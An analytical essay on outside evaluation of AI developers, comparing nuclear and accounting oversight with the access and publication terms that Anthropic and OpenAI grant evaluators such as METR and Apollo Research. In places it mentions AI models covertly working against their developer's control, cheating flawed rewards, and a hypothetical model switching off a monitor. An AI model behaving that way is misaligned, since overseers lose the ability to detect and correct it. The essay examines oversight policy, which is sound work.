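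METR's access had already caused friction inside OpenAI. Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little. A company has good reason to investigate a leak about the design of its models, and disappearing messages make it hard to establish afterwards what an employee shared.

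The public evidence doesn't show which side is right. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, and it may have legal reasons for its silence. But KJZZ paraphrased OpenAI as saying that the mishandling "went beyond" their work with an evaluator, which suggests that this work was at least part of the complaint.

The effect on other employees depends less on who is right. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties. Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both have a grievance, but an employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, and the safest response is to tell evaluators as little as possible. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic relied on employees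 to object if the company's answers were false. If employees stay silent, an evaluator can lose much of its independent information even if its contract doesn't change.

The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI says it strongly agrees with the letter's recommendations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz considered the clarity of those rules a key early test of whether OpenAI meant it. Good rules would name the off-limits subjects and the approved channels for everything else, and would protect an employee who answers an evaluator's question in good faith.

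### Which remedies would help

Koivula and Tlaie have proposed an arrangement for AI similar to Gujarat's. Each developer would pay perhaps 0.05% of its investment in general-purpose AI into a common fund. In 2025 they estimated this at $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors.

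Having a shared fund choose and pay assessors would stop a single developer from rewarding a lenient assessor with more work. But developers as a group would still supply most of the money, and Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to help set the fund up. If contributions were voluntary, companies could stop contributing when the fund was strict, so a compulsory levy would be safer. The fund would also need the power to make a company accept its chosen assessor, even if the company would prefer another one.

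Koivula and Tlaie also recommend rotating assessors, so that each works with a developer only for a set period. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, and the auditors reported falsely anyway. A new auditor has the same reason to be lenient as the old one if the company chooses both. Rotation might do more good when someone else chooses, but an evaluator may need months to learn how an AI company's internal systems work, and rotation loses that knowledge. It may be better to keep an experienced evaluator and regularly bring in a different second reviewer, who can question assumptions the evaluator has come to share with the company's staff.

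Rules about shares, such as the ban that Brundage and colleagues propose for lead auditors, deal with a narrower problem. The evaluator Apollo Research, in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), instead keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off its evaluation. Either rule seems sensible for the people who write the conclusions. A ban on everyone who has ever held shares would exclude many of those who know the systems best, particularly former employees who can't yet sell. Neither rule covers someone who owns nothing but hopes to join the developer next year, though the waiting period Brundage and colleagues propose would help with that.

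Disclosure is easy, and most of the damage in the FrontierMath case came from the lack of it. It can't remove a reviewer's reason to be lenient, but it helps readers decide how much to trust the result. METR's disclosures about its pilot would have been more useful with counts, such as how many redactions it accepted, how many it contested and how many companies withdrew. METR could publish these without revealing any company's secrets.

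Evaluators have also begun to write rules for themselves. They differ most on whether to take money:

| | Money from the developers it evaluates | Other rules on conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|
| METR | None, though it accepts free access and computing | Discloses in its reports any conflict it can't remove |
| Apollo Research | Usually asks for a market-rate fee, never dependent on the result | Takes no separate grants or investments from those developers |
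| SecureBio | Sometimes asks for its costs, never dependent on the result | Discloses whether it received funding, and other relevant conflicts |

Apollo Research argues that evaluators should earn fair pay, as in older industries, until a better system exists. This is reasonable, because donations may not cover regular audits of every large developer. But a promise that the fee won't depend on the result covers only the current contract. The developer can still decide not to hire the evaluator again after an unwelcome report.

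SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard that METR staff helped write for the AI Evaluator Forum. It covers independence, access and transparency. As SecureBio applies it, the evaluator chooses its own methods, controls the analysis and the writing, and states publicly if its access was too limited to assess something properly.

The evaluators who wrote these rules also enforce them, and their only real way to enforce them against a developer is to refuse the work. An evaluator that refuses alone may lose its place to a more accommodating competitor. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standard terms of engagement, so that a developer can't choose the evaluator that asks for least. Without a law to impose such terms, evaluators could partly achieve this by each publishing the minimum it will accept. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, and they would find it hard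 to explain why every qualified one had turned them down.

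## Should the report go to the producer or to the public?

Even if evaluators were paid in a better way, someone would still have to decide who reads their reports. A developer's staff may say less to evaluators if they expect to read their own words in the news, but the developer can more easily ignore a report that the public never sees. Too few AI reviews exist to show which effect is larger.

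Nuclear power and accounting have both had reviewers for decades, but they have differed on whether the public can read the reviews. The companies that run US reactors keep theirs confidential. US audit firms used to let the public read theirs, but a public inspector later took over the reviews and published less than the firms had.

### Confidential visits to nuclear plants

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Later that year, the companies that ran US reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its directors told the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that the industry had "equated safety with compliance with regulation". They wanted INPO to hold plants to a higher standard than the law did.

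INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. It makes a major visit to each US plant about every two years. The largest teams have 18 to 25 experts, including staff from other plants. They watch crews handle simulated emergencies, observe refuelling and maintenance where they can, and compare what they see with written standards in 15 areas. INPO rates the plant from 1 to 5 and tells the owner's chief executive the result in person. It also monitors performance data between visits and gives more attention to plants that seem to be declining.

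INPO has about 375 staff, some on loan from the operators, and it expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025. Its budget is about $110 million, mostly dues from 22 members. That averages $5 million per member, similar to what Brundage and colleagues think a high-assurance AI audit would cost each year.

INPO can't fine a company or close a plant. It relies on pressure from other executives, who dislike having a weak plant in the industry, and from insurers. If a company doesn't respond, INPO's chief executive contacts the company's chief executive, then its board, and as a last resort can suspend the company's membership. INPO also sends its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the operators own together, and the results affect what members pay.

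Devanney, a blogger and scathing critic of the NRC, argues that shared liability made this pressure effective. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all reactor operators contribute to compensation after a serious accident at any one plant, so each has a financial interest in the safety of the others. Devanney adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Rees makes a related point in the title of *Hostages of Each Other*, which presents the industry's self-regulation after Three Mile Island as a surprising success.

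Plants did improve. According to INPO, unplanned shutdowns have become much rarer, safety systems are more reliable, and fewer plants get low ratings. But INPO is describing its own achievements, and there was no comparison group of plants without it. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade association, NEI, also credits the operators and the NRC. Owners had a commercial reason to improve too, because a reactor stops earning money when it shuts down.

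### The regulator behind the private reviews

INPO's reports are confidential, but the NRC reads them as well as the plant's owner. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), by GAO, Congress's investigative office, explains that NRC inspectors stationed at each plant had to read the reports. They checked that the findings broadly matched the NRC's own and that the company had reported any significant safety problem. They could not take copies or base regulatory action on the reports.

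INPO also accepts a duty to the regulator, the NRC. If it learns that a company has broken federal safety rules, it tells the company to report the violation and makes sure that the NRC hears about it. The NRC also conducts its own inspections and can impose penalties, so a plant that ignores INPO's private advice still has to satisfy a public body.

The danger is that the regulator starts to leave the work to the private reviewer. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". GAO investigated a few years later and found no evidence that the NRC was then using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But it did find that in 1982 the NRC had cut one type of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO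 was doing similar work, even though one purpose of those inspections had been to judge how effective INPO was.

GAO also found that some safety warnings did not reach the public. The NRC and INPO both warned plants about faults that might occur elsewhere, but only the NRC published its warnings. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC did not issue a warning because INPO had already sent one. The NRC issued about 180 in that period, so the public missed roughly 6% of the total. One of the missing warnings concerned badly adjusted relief valves at three plants, a fault that could disable a safety system.

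Plant operators got the information they needed in these cases, and the public could still read many of the basic facts in companies' incident reports. But the public couldn't see that the NRC's own staff thought the problem might affect other plants. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its warnings regardless of what INPO had sent.

### Davis-Besse and Fukushima

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows how much a review can miss. In 1979 the NRC identified a possible problem in the plant's feedwater system, which helps remove heat from the reactor. It recommended an extra pump but gave the company time to consider alternatives. A team of experienced NRC inspectors examined the plant's management controls in the summer of 1984. A series of equipment failures and operator errors later disabled the system before the company had installed the pump.

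This was a failure of public inspection at least as much as of private review. GAO reports that the NRC then switched to inspections that follow one safety system, including its hardware, from design to testing. AI reviewers who mostly read policies and interview managers could make the same mistake.

Davis-Besse had a worse problem in 2002, when workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a deep cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining still held back the pressurised water. INPO had been evaluating plants for two decades by then, and in 2003 it started special visits to look for this type of leak and corrosion. Because its reports are confidential, outsiders can't easily tell whether its evaluators missed the warning signs or the company ignored their advice, two failures that would need different remedies.

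International reviews had limits too. After the Chernobyl disaster, reactor operators around the world formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which organises similar peer visits. The company that ran Fukushima Daiichi was a member. In March 2011 a tsunami far higher than the plant's defences flooded it, and three reactors melted down. WANO's reviewers had concentrated on how well staff ran a plant and had largely not questioned its design. WANO widened the scope of its reviews after the accident.

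Publishing the earlier reviews would have let outsiders see what the reviewers were leaving out. A geologist who read several of them might have asked why none discussed tsunamis. Publication would not necessarily have helped, though, because a reviewer who never questions the height of a sea wall has nothing to publish about it.

### Accounting reviews that clients could read

US accounting is an example of peer review with public results. For about 25 years, audit firms, which check other companies' accounts, also checked one another. Under a programme the profession created after scandals in the 1970s, each firm that audited listed companies was reviewed every three years. The reviewers interviewed staff, inspected manuals and checked a sample of past audits. A firm could usually choose its reviewer, but two firms could not review each other.

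In this system, the reviewers were peers, but the profession's national body published their reports. The reviewer gave an overall opinion and listed any significant weaknesses. An "unmodified" opinion meant the reviewer had found nothing serious, a "modified" one meant serious weaknesses, and an "adverse" one meant very serious ones.

Critics said that firms were simply doing each other favours. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, tested whether the opinions told clients anything. They collected 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003 and counted the listed companies that each audit firm gained and lost in the following year:

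| Opinion | Reviews | Average change in clients | Firms with a net gain | Firms with a net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, no weaknesses | 453 | +3.5% | 13.2% | 6.4% |
| Unmodified, with weaknesses | 507 | −0.3% | 14.0% | 13.8% |
| Modified or adverse | 41 | −6.8% | 4.9% | 29.3% |

Clients might have been leaving bad firms for other reasons, so Hilary and Lennox also looked at the year before each opinion and found no such pattern. Client changes were linked only to weaknesses that clients could not have seen for themselves. Firms with clean opinions were also less likely to have had clients that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later pursued over misleading accounts. The reviews therefore seem to have contained information, and enough clients seem to have used it to affect the firms' business.

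The critics still had a point. Only 41 of the 1,001 opinions were modified or adverse, and reviewers tended to be kinder to firms they didn't compete with. *Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found that 18 of 26 firms with a modified or adverse opinion changed reviewers before the next review (69%), compared with 283 of the other 881 (32%). A firm that can replace a harsh reviewer may be able to get a better opinion by hiring a different one.

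Reviewers can apparently be too lenient overall and still distinguish better firms from worse ones. That is useful to a client choosing among hundreds of audit firms. It would be less useful for AI, where the public needs to know whether a particular model is dangerous, and lenient reviewers could be wrong about every developer.

### A public inspector that published less

The system lost its remaining credibility when Enron collapsed. In December 2001 Deloitte & Touche gave Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, a clean review, shortly before Andersen admitted shredding documents about Enron. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The PCAOB's *Independent Oversight of the Auditing Profession* describes how US policy moved from a fairly hands-off approach to supervised self-regulation,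 and then to independent oversight required by law.

The PCAOB solved the most obvious problems of independence. Listed companies fund it through compulsory fees, the SEC appoints its board, and audit firms can't choose their inspectors. LSE Business Review's *Should auditors be reviewed by peers or should the state do it* (2016) discusses the common objection that government inspectors are more independent than practising auditors but lack their expertise. The PCAOB answered that its inspectors averaged 12 years in practice.

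But its public reports left out much of what the old ones had contained:

| | Peer review | PCAOB inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer? | Usually the audit firm | The PCAOB |
| How often? | Every three years | Every year for firms with at least 100 listed clients, every three years for others |
| Does the public see faults in audits? | Yes, if they suggest a wider problem | Yes, if they are serious, for each audit inspected |
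| Does the public see faults in the firm's quality controls? | Yes | Only if the firm fails to fix them within a year |
| Is there an overall opinion? | Yes | No |

Lennox and Pittman repeated the client test on 545 PCAOB reports issued from 2005 to 2007 and found no significant link between the number of faults in a report and the clients the firm later gained or lost. The result held when they accounted for how serious the faults were, whether the firm disputed them, and whether the findings might have leaked early. The PCAOB was new, so clients may not yet have learned how to use its reports.

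The omissions probably explain much of the difference. Lennox and Pittman found that, of the types of weakness in the old peer reviews, clients reacted most clearly to faults in quality controls, such as poor supervision or training. Clients also responded to the overall opinion. The new reports normally omitted both. Without them, a list of mistakes in particular audits is hard to interpret, especially because the PCAOB examined more audits at large firms and so found more mistakes there.

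Audits may have got better even though clients knew less. In an earlier version of the same research, reported by CFO magazine, Lennox and Pittman concluded that the PCAOB played a "remedial role" by getting auditors to improve. Their published paper cites other studies that found better audits after 2002. In one sample of 316 reports on small audit firms, 22 disclosed that an inspection had led a client to correct its published accounts, so inspectors were evidently catching some mistakes that mattered.

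This evidence can't show how much of the improvement came from the PCAOB, since the law that created it also changed many other things and the Enron scandal had frightened the whole profession. But it suggests that a report can improve the work under review without informing the public. If regulators judge AI reviews only by how many faults developers fix, they may not notice that customers and legislators are learning little.

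The PCAOB also seems to have used the old peer reviews to decide which firms to inspect first. Among the firms it inspected in 2004 that had an earlier peer review, 12% had received a modified or adverse opinion, compared with 3% of those it inspected in 2005 and none in the next two years. An AI auditor could use specialists' reviews in the same way if the specialists were free to share them.

### A year to fix the problem

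The rule about quality controls was a compromise between secrecy and publication. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the PCAOB may publish its criticisms of a firm's quality controls only if the firm fails to address them to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months of the inspection report.

The threat gives a firm a strong reason to act, and the delay gives it time to do so before clients panic. The firm also doesn't decide whether it has fixed the problem. But if a firm fixes ten serious weaknesses in time, clients can't distinguish it from a firm that had none. Hilary and Lennox worried that this would weaken the commercial incentive to have good controls in the first place, and thought it might be better to publish the weaknesses immediately. When they asked the PCAOB for the reason behind the rule, it told them only that Congress had decided it.

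Lennox and Pittman calculated that the PCAOB took an average of 8.5 months to issue a report after an inspection ended. Firms then had another 12 months to fix any faults, so the public would typically wait more than 20 months to learn about one that a firm had failed to fix. Audit firms change slowly enough for that information to remain useful. Anthropic publishes a new risk report every three to six months, so on the same timetable its critics would be reading about models it had replaced long before.

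### How much candour is worth

INPO gave GAO several reasons for secrecy. Staff would be less open if the public could read the results, it said, and companies would become defensive and aim only to meet the legal minimum. It also feared that publication would turn it into a second regulator. These reasons are plausible, but INPO had an interest in the answer, and it gave GAO no measurement of how much less open staff would be.

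Suppose a reviewer learns of a share *c* of the faults in a company, and the company fixes a share *f* of those. The company then fixes a share *c* × *f* of all its faults. Secrecy should raise *c* and publicity should raise *f*, so choosing between them involves a trade-off.

If a confidential reviewer learned of 80% of the faults but the company fixed only half of those, it would fix 40% of all faults. If publication meant that the reviewer learned of only 60% but led the company to fix 90% of those, it would fix 54%. Confidentiality would therefore lead to more fixes only if the company fixed more than about two-thirds of the faults it learned of in private (0.54 ÷ 0.8 = 0.675).

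The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why frankness alone doesn't justify any confidential arrangement. Something other than publicity must also make the company act. US reactor operators faced pressure from insurers, fellow executives and the NRC. A developer that receives a private report and faces no such pressure can save money by doing nothing.

The accounting reviews also suggest that publicity doesn't necessarily stop reviewers from finding faults. Of the 1,001 reviews that Hilary and Lennox studied, 548 disclosed at least one weakness, even though everyone involved knew clients could read them. Publicity may have made reviewers reluctant to give harsh overall opinions, but they still disclosed enough for clients to act on.

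The calculation leaves out one benefit of publication. Customers can avoid a risky product, and legislators can change the law, even if the company never fixes the fault.

### Would confidential review work for AI?

INPO attributes its success to the involvement of chief executives, a consistent focus on safety, broad support from the industry, accountability, independence and confidentiality. AI developers could copy most of these by agreement. They would find it harder to copy the circumstances that made operators take INPO seriously:

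| Condition | US reactor operators | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| One company's accident hurts the others | Yes, through shared compensation costs and public fear of all reactors | Partly, since new laws would affect everyone, but customers can move to a rival |
| Every company takes part | Yes | No |
| Companies can let rivals' staff inspect them | Yes, although some now compete | Only to a small extent |
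| A bad review costs money | Yes, through insurance | Not reliably |
| A strong regulator makes its own inspections | Yes | Not in the United States |
| Routine data give early warning | Yes, such as unplanned shutdowns and equipment failures | Partly, since incidents occur but companies may not detect them |

Competition is probably the hardest difference to overcome. An AI developer could lose its lead by showing a rival how it trains its models, whereas a reactor operator loses little by showing another operator how it maintains its pumps. In their 2025 exchange, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models but did not inspect each other's training. A body like INPO could hire permanent staff who don't return to the companies, but it would then lose some of the current expertise that makes INPO's visits useful.

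AI developers share some risk, because a catastrophe caused by one company's model could lead governments to restrict all of them. But a company in a close race may benefit when a competitor has to stop and repair its safeguards. Reactor operators rarely gained much from a shutdown at someone else's plant, and they had learned from the accident at Three Mile Island how much they could lose. AI developers might cooperate more after a disaster of their own.

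Insurance and regulation could come sooner. An insurer that received the full reports could charge a careless developer more without revealing trade secrets to the public. A regulator could read them too, as NRC inspectors read INPO's reports at nuclear plants. Under the White House accord's plan, auditors' reports would go to a committee of the company's own board. Unless an insurer or regulator also saw them, this would copy INPO's secrecy without the outside pressure that supported it.

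Until those pressures exist, permanently private reviews are a poor fit for AI developers. Developers could still see a review privately before publication, as Anthropic did when METR sent it drafts for comment. Thirty days would be a more sensible starting point for this private period than the PCAOB's year, and it should be shorter if people are already using the model. The reviewer, not the developer, should decide whether a repair is good enough.

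The reviewer could immediately publish an overall opinion and the number of serious faults, because neither would help an attacker. The details of a working method for bypassing a safeguard could stay private until the developer had fixed the fault, as in coordinated flaw reporting, but the reviewer should then publish that the fault had existed.

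## What reviewers may see and publish at Anthropic and OpenAI

A reviewer can publish its overall opinion only if its contract with the AI developer allows it. Some contracts let the developer block the whole review (a publication veto). Others let the developer remove specified information (a redaction right), and the reviewer can publish the rest.

OpenAI still had a veto over publication in June 2026, when METR tested its model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR good access, including the model's unedited reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. But METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve what it published because it had received sensitive information. Lawyers can reasonably check a text for trade secrets, but it is harder to see why a communications team, whose job is to protect the company's reputation,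 should approve an independent evaluation.

By the middle of November both companies had announced new terms. Anthropic gave up more control than OpenAI did, at least on paper.

### The argument over publication

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". But on October 5 both companies were still asking for strict control over publication, according to two people quoted in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story published by The Indian Express. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by October 8.

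Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. However, it reserved the right to approve reports by firms that were new to it. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

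The two accounts are closer than they look. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If the developer also decides what counts as confidential, redaction gives it nearly as much control over a report as approving the text would.

The companies' main worry was that an evaluator's staff would carry secrets to a competitor. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer (working inside it with nearly an employee's access) from working at another at the same time. METR now has agreements with both companies, so if either adopted the second rule, it must apply to individuals, not organisations. A rule for organisations would have been very restrictive, because so few can do this work.

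Leaks are a reasonable concern. METR (2026) describes regular reviews of who can see confidential material, along with security tests and audits at least once a year. But METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to some public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators will also remember what they have read, however good the security is. Developers already face that risk when an employee leaves for a rival, and they manage it with contracts rather than by keeping staff away from the work.

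Having an employee watch the evaluators would do more harm than the other proposals, because few people will tell an evaluator that their manager ignored a warning if a colleague is in the room taking notes.

Evaluators had published a letter in September asking for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that protection from retaliation matters because evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

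METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack after feedback from OpenAI, which also redacted non-public information. They stood by their findings and said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said that when drafting, editing and redacting, they considered the risk that a harsh experience might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. That is a sensible concern for an evaluator, but it means a developer can influence a report without having a veto or asking for changes.

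Reviewers' access can also be more limited than it appears. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, which grew to six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) A team with six weeks might have read more of the transcripts itself.

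### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on October 15. It is creating three tiers of evaluator, according to a Reuters story published as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge in public.
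- Those in the top tier have similar publication rights, and their access is close to an employee's.

METR is the only evaluator in the top tier so far. Six of its staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. After the dismissals at OpenAI, that encouragement may be as valuable as the access to systems, because Anthropic employees don't have to guess whether talking to METR is part of their job.

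Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture stay off limits. CNA gives much the same list for what Anthropic can redact, but mentions only "certain" details of architecture. METR can probably do most of its work without customer data. The other two exclusions could matter more:

- *Privileged information.* When something goes badly wrong, a company's lawyers often run the investigation, and their work may then be privileged. An evaluator who wants to know how Anthropic handled an incident could find that the frankest account of it is one of the documents it can't read.
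- *Architecture.* This is the model's internal design. If a new design let a model do more of its thinking without writing it down, Anthropic would find the model harder to monitor, and an evaluator would need to know that.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Readers can't check for themselves whether a redaction is justified, but public criticism from METR would embarrass Anthropic, so the company has some reason to redact sparingly.

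Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The access is similar, but METR lacks the inspectors' authority. A bank can't remove its inspectors, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

The lowest tier is much more like the older contracts. It covers SecureBio's review of the August risk report. Anthropic's other partners, including Faculty, also have more limited access and publication rights than METR. Anthropic says that new firms need time to learn how its models work and to build a working relationship. That is a good reason for Anthropic to comment on a draft, and some reason for it to be careful with secrets. It is a weak reason to let Anthropic block the whole report, because redactions alone could protect its secrets.

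A veto can mislead readers even when every published review is honest. Suppose a developer commissions ten narrow reviews, three of them find a serious problem, and the developer blocks two of those three. Readers then see one serious problem in eight reviews, a rate of 12.5% instead of the actual 30%. There is no sign that Anthropic has done this, and SecureBio has already published a pilot review of the previous risk report. But Anthropic could easily remove the doubt by disclosing how many reviews it has commissioned and how many it has declined to approve.

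The report on a developer benefits most from reviewers who don't share METR's assumptions, but they are also the most likely to be new to Anthropic and so to start out under a veto in the tier system.

### The terms METR asked for

On October 14, a day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* divides the work it wants to do into three subjects:

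- *Alignment:* what a developer's internal incidents reveal about its models, and whether training may be hiding evidence of worse behaviour.
- *Control:* whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
- *Research acceleration:* how much AI is speeding up the growth of the company's AI capabilities.

For experiments on unreleased models, METR would ideally have the same access to code and computing systems, including the training code, as an employee studying the same question. A reviewer can read about an incident in a transcript, but may need to recreate the conditions and change one thing at a time to find out why it happened.

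Anthropic's terms for METR match these requests fairly well. They directly address redactions, and Anthropic encourages the staff conversations that METR wanted. The request for timely publication will be harder to satisfy, because METR's work on a model is most useful while the model is in use, and an argument over a redaction could easily last longer than that. A fixed deadline would help. If the two sides still disagreed at the deadline, METR could publish without the disputed passage and say that it objected to the removal.

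### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations on November 16. They are pilots, each with its own subject:

| | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Four months; mostly pre-approved staff; OpenAI can withhold information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its monitors may have missed | One training run |
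| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks; no public results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries many tasks and receives rewards for good results. Flaws in the rewards can teach it to cheat.)

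Apollo Research has published the most about its terms. Its team of six will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting OpenAI's control, that strong tests don't draw out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. These are good claims to test, partly because each could turn out to be false. OpenAI will supply selected models and training data, records of flagged behaviour, and the computing power for Apollo Research to run its own tests.

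OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It can ask for confidential information to be redacted, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and what readers can no longer assess, according to the terms quoted by thezvi.

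Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI staff tell it in conversation only if it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer says that a model once switched off a monitor and that the team treated it as a bug. Apollo Research could search the monitoring records for the incident and publish it if it was there. If the incident wasn't in the records, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refused, readers would know that it had declined to attest to something, but perhaps not what.

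A fair argument for this rule is that employees misremember things and repeat rumours, and a company shouldn't have to answer for every casual remark. But the rule works badly for facts that leave little record and that people learn mainly by talking to staff, such as whether a manager discouraged someone from raising a concern.

OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo Research can talk to. If someone outside the approved group approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about their manager therefore can't raise it privately, which METR had asked developers to allow. OpenAI told NPR, whose story Boise State Public Radio carried, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. That helps assessors who already know whom to ask for, but employees who volunteer something unexpected are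 often more useful sources.

METR's agreement with OpenAI is narrower than the assessment METR had proposed, as OpenAI says in a footnote. METR wanted to survey misaligned behaviour broadly but will examine one training run. Within that run it can set its own priorities, choose its experiments, and sample saved copies of the model, test records and monitoring records. OpenAI sensibly chose its largest run, which probably has the most influence on its next models. But METR can't conclude much about how common a problem is across the company from a run that OpenAI picked. There is only preliminary agreement on a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

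Transluce will check whether OpenAI's alignment evaluations cover the right things. It plans a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions. The follow-up may be more important, because even good tests are of little use if nobody acts on the results.

Goodfire, which makes tools for studying what happens inside a model, hardly belongs in the same group. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training and fix unwanted behaviour, and it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also noted a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had turned the idea down. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count as an outside check on the company.

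### Does this meet Altman's pledge?

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", but the November agreements don't provide it. The assessors see selected material for a limited time. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work, according to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale. She told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams.

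The three researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed in October saw the announcement as a retreat. Mikita Balesni recalled watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access during his last week there. He said he had asked colleagues why the negotiations were continuing when Altman had already made the commitment publicly, and nobody had a good answer. All three argued that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants.

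OpenAI says in its defence that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said assessors would get deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under review. In a blog post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company also said the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord. That is plausible, but Altman asked for much more than the accord includes.

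Ahmad's point has some merit, because an evaluator with one clear claim to test may learn more from the right training records than from months of reading Slack. But this works only if the evaluator tests the right claim, and OpenAI agreed the scope of each project in advance. Mowshowitz noticed that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considered the main job of an embedded evaluator. An assessor who sees only approved documents probably won't come across a broken commitment by accident, as someone with an employee's access might.

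He was still glad the projects are happening, since nobody had forced OpenAI to choose credible partners. That seems right. The studies are useful and better than those the public had a year ago, but OpenAI should either say when it will provide employee-like access or admit that it has changed its mind.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Less information is available about the other large American developers. The White House accord covers Google, Meta and xAI but doesn't specify how reviewers should work. Google DeepMind and xAI also supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown in AI development, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in an essay that month, but a company can support slower development without hosting evaluators from METR.

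Google and Meta both took part in the pilot that METR, an outside evaluator, ran in early 2026. They could redact material from the report but had no right to approve it. xAI has given METR access to models, but none of METR's 15 reports on particular models covers one made by Google, Meta or xAI.

Under the accord's timetable, all three companies must hire auditors by the end of December. When they do, they could publish the main terms without helping a competitor: what the auditor can see, who can stop publication, and what the auditor can say about redactions.

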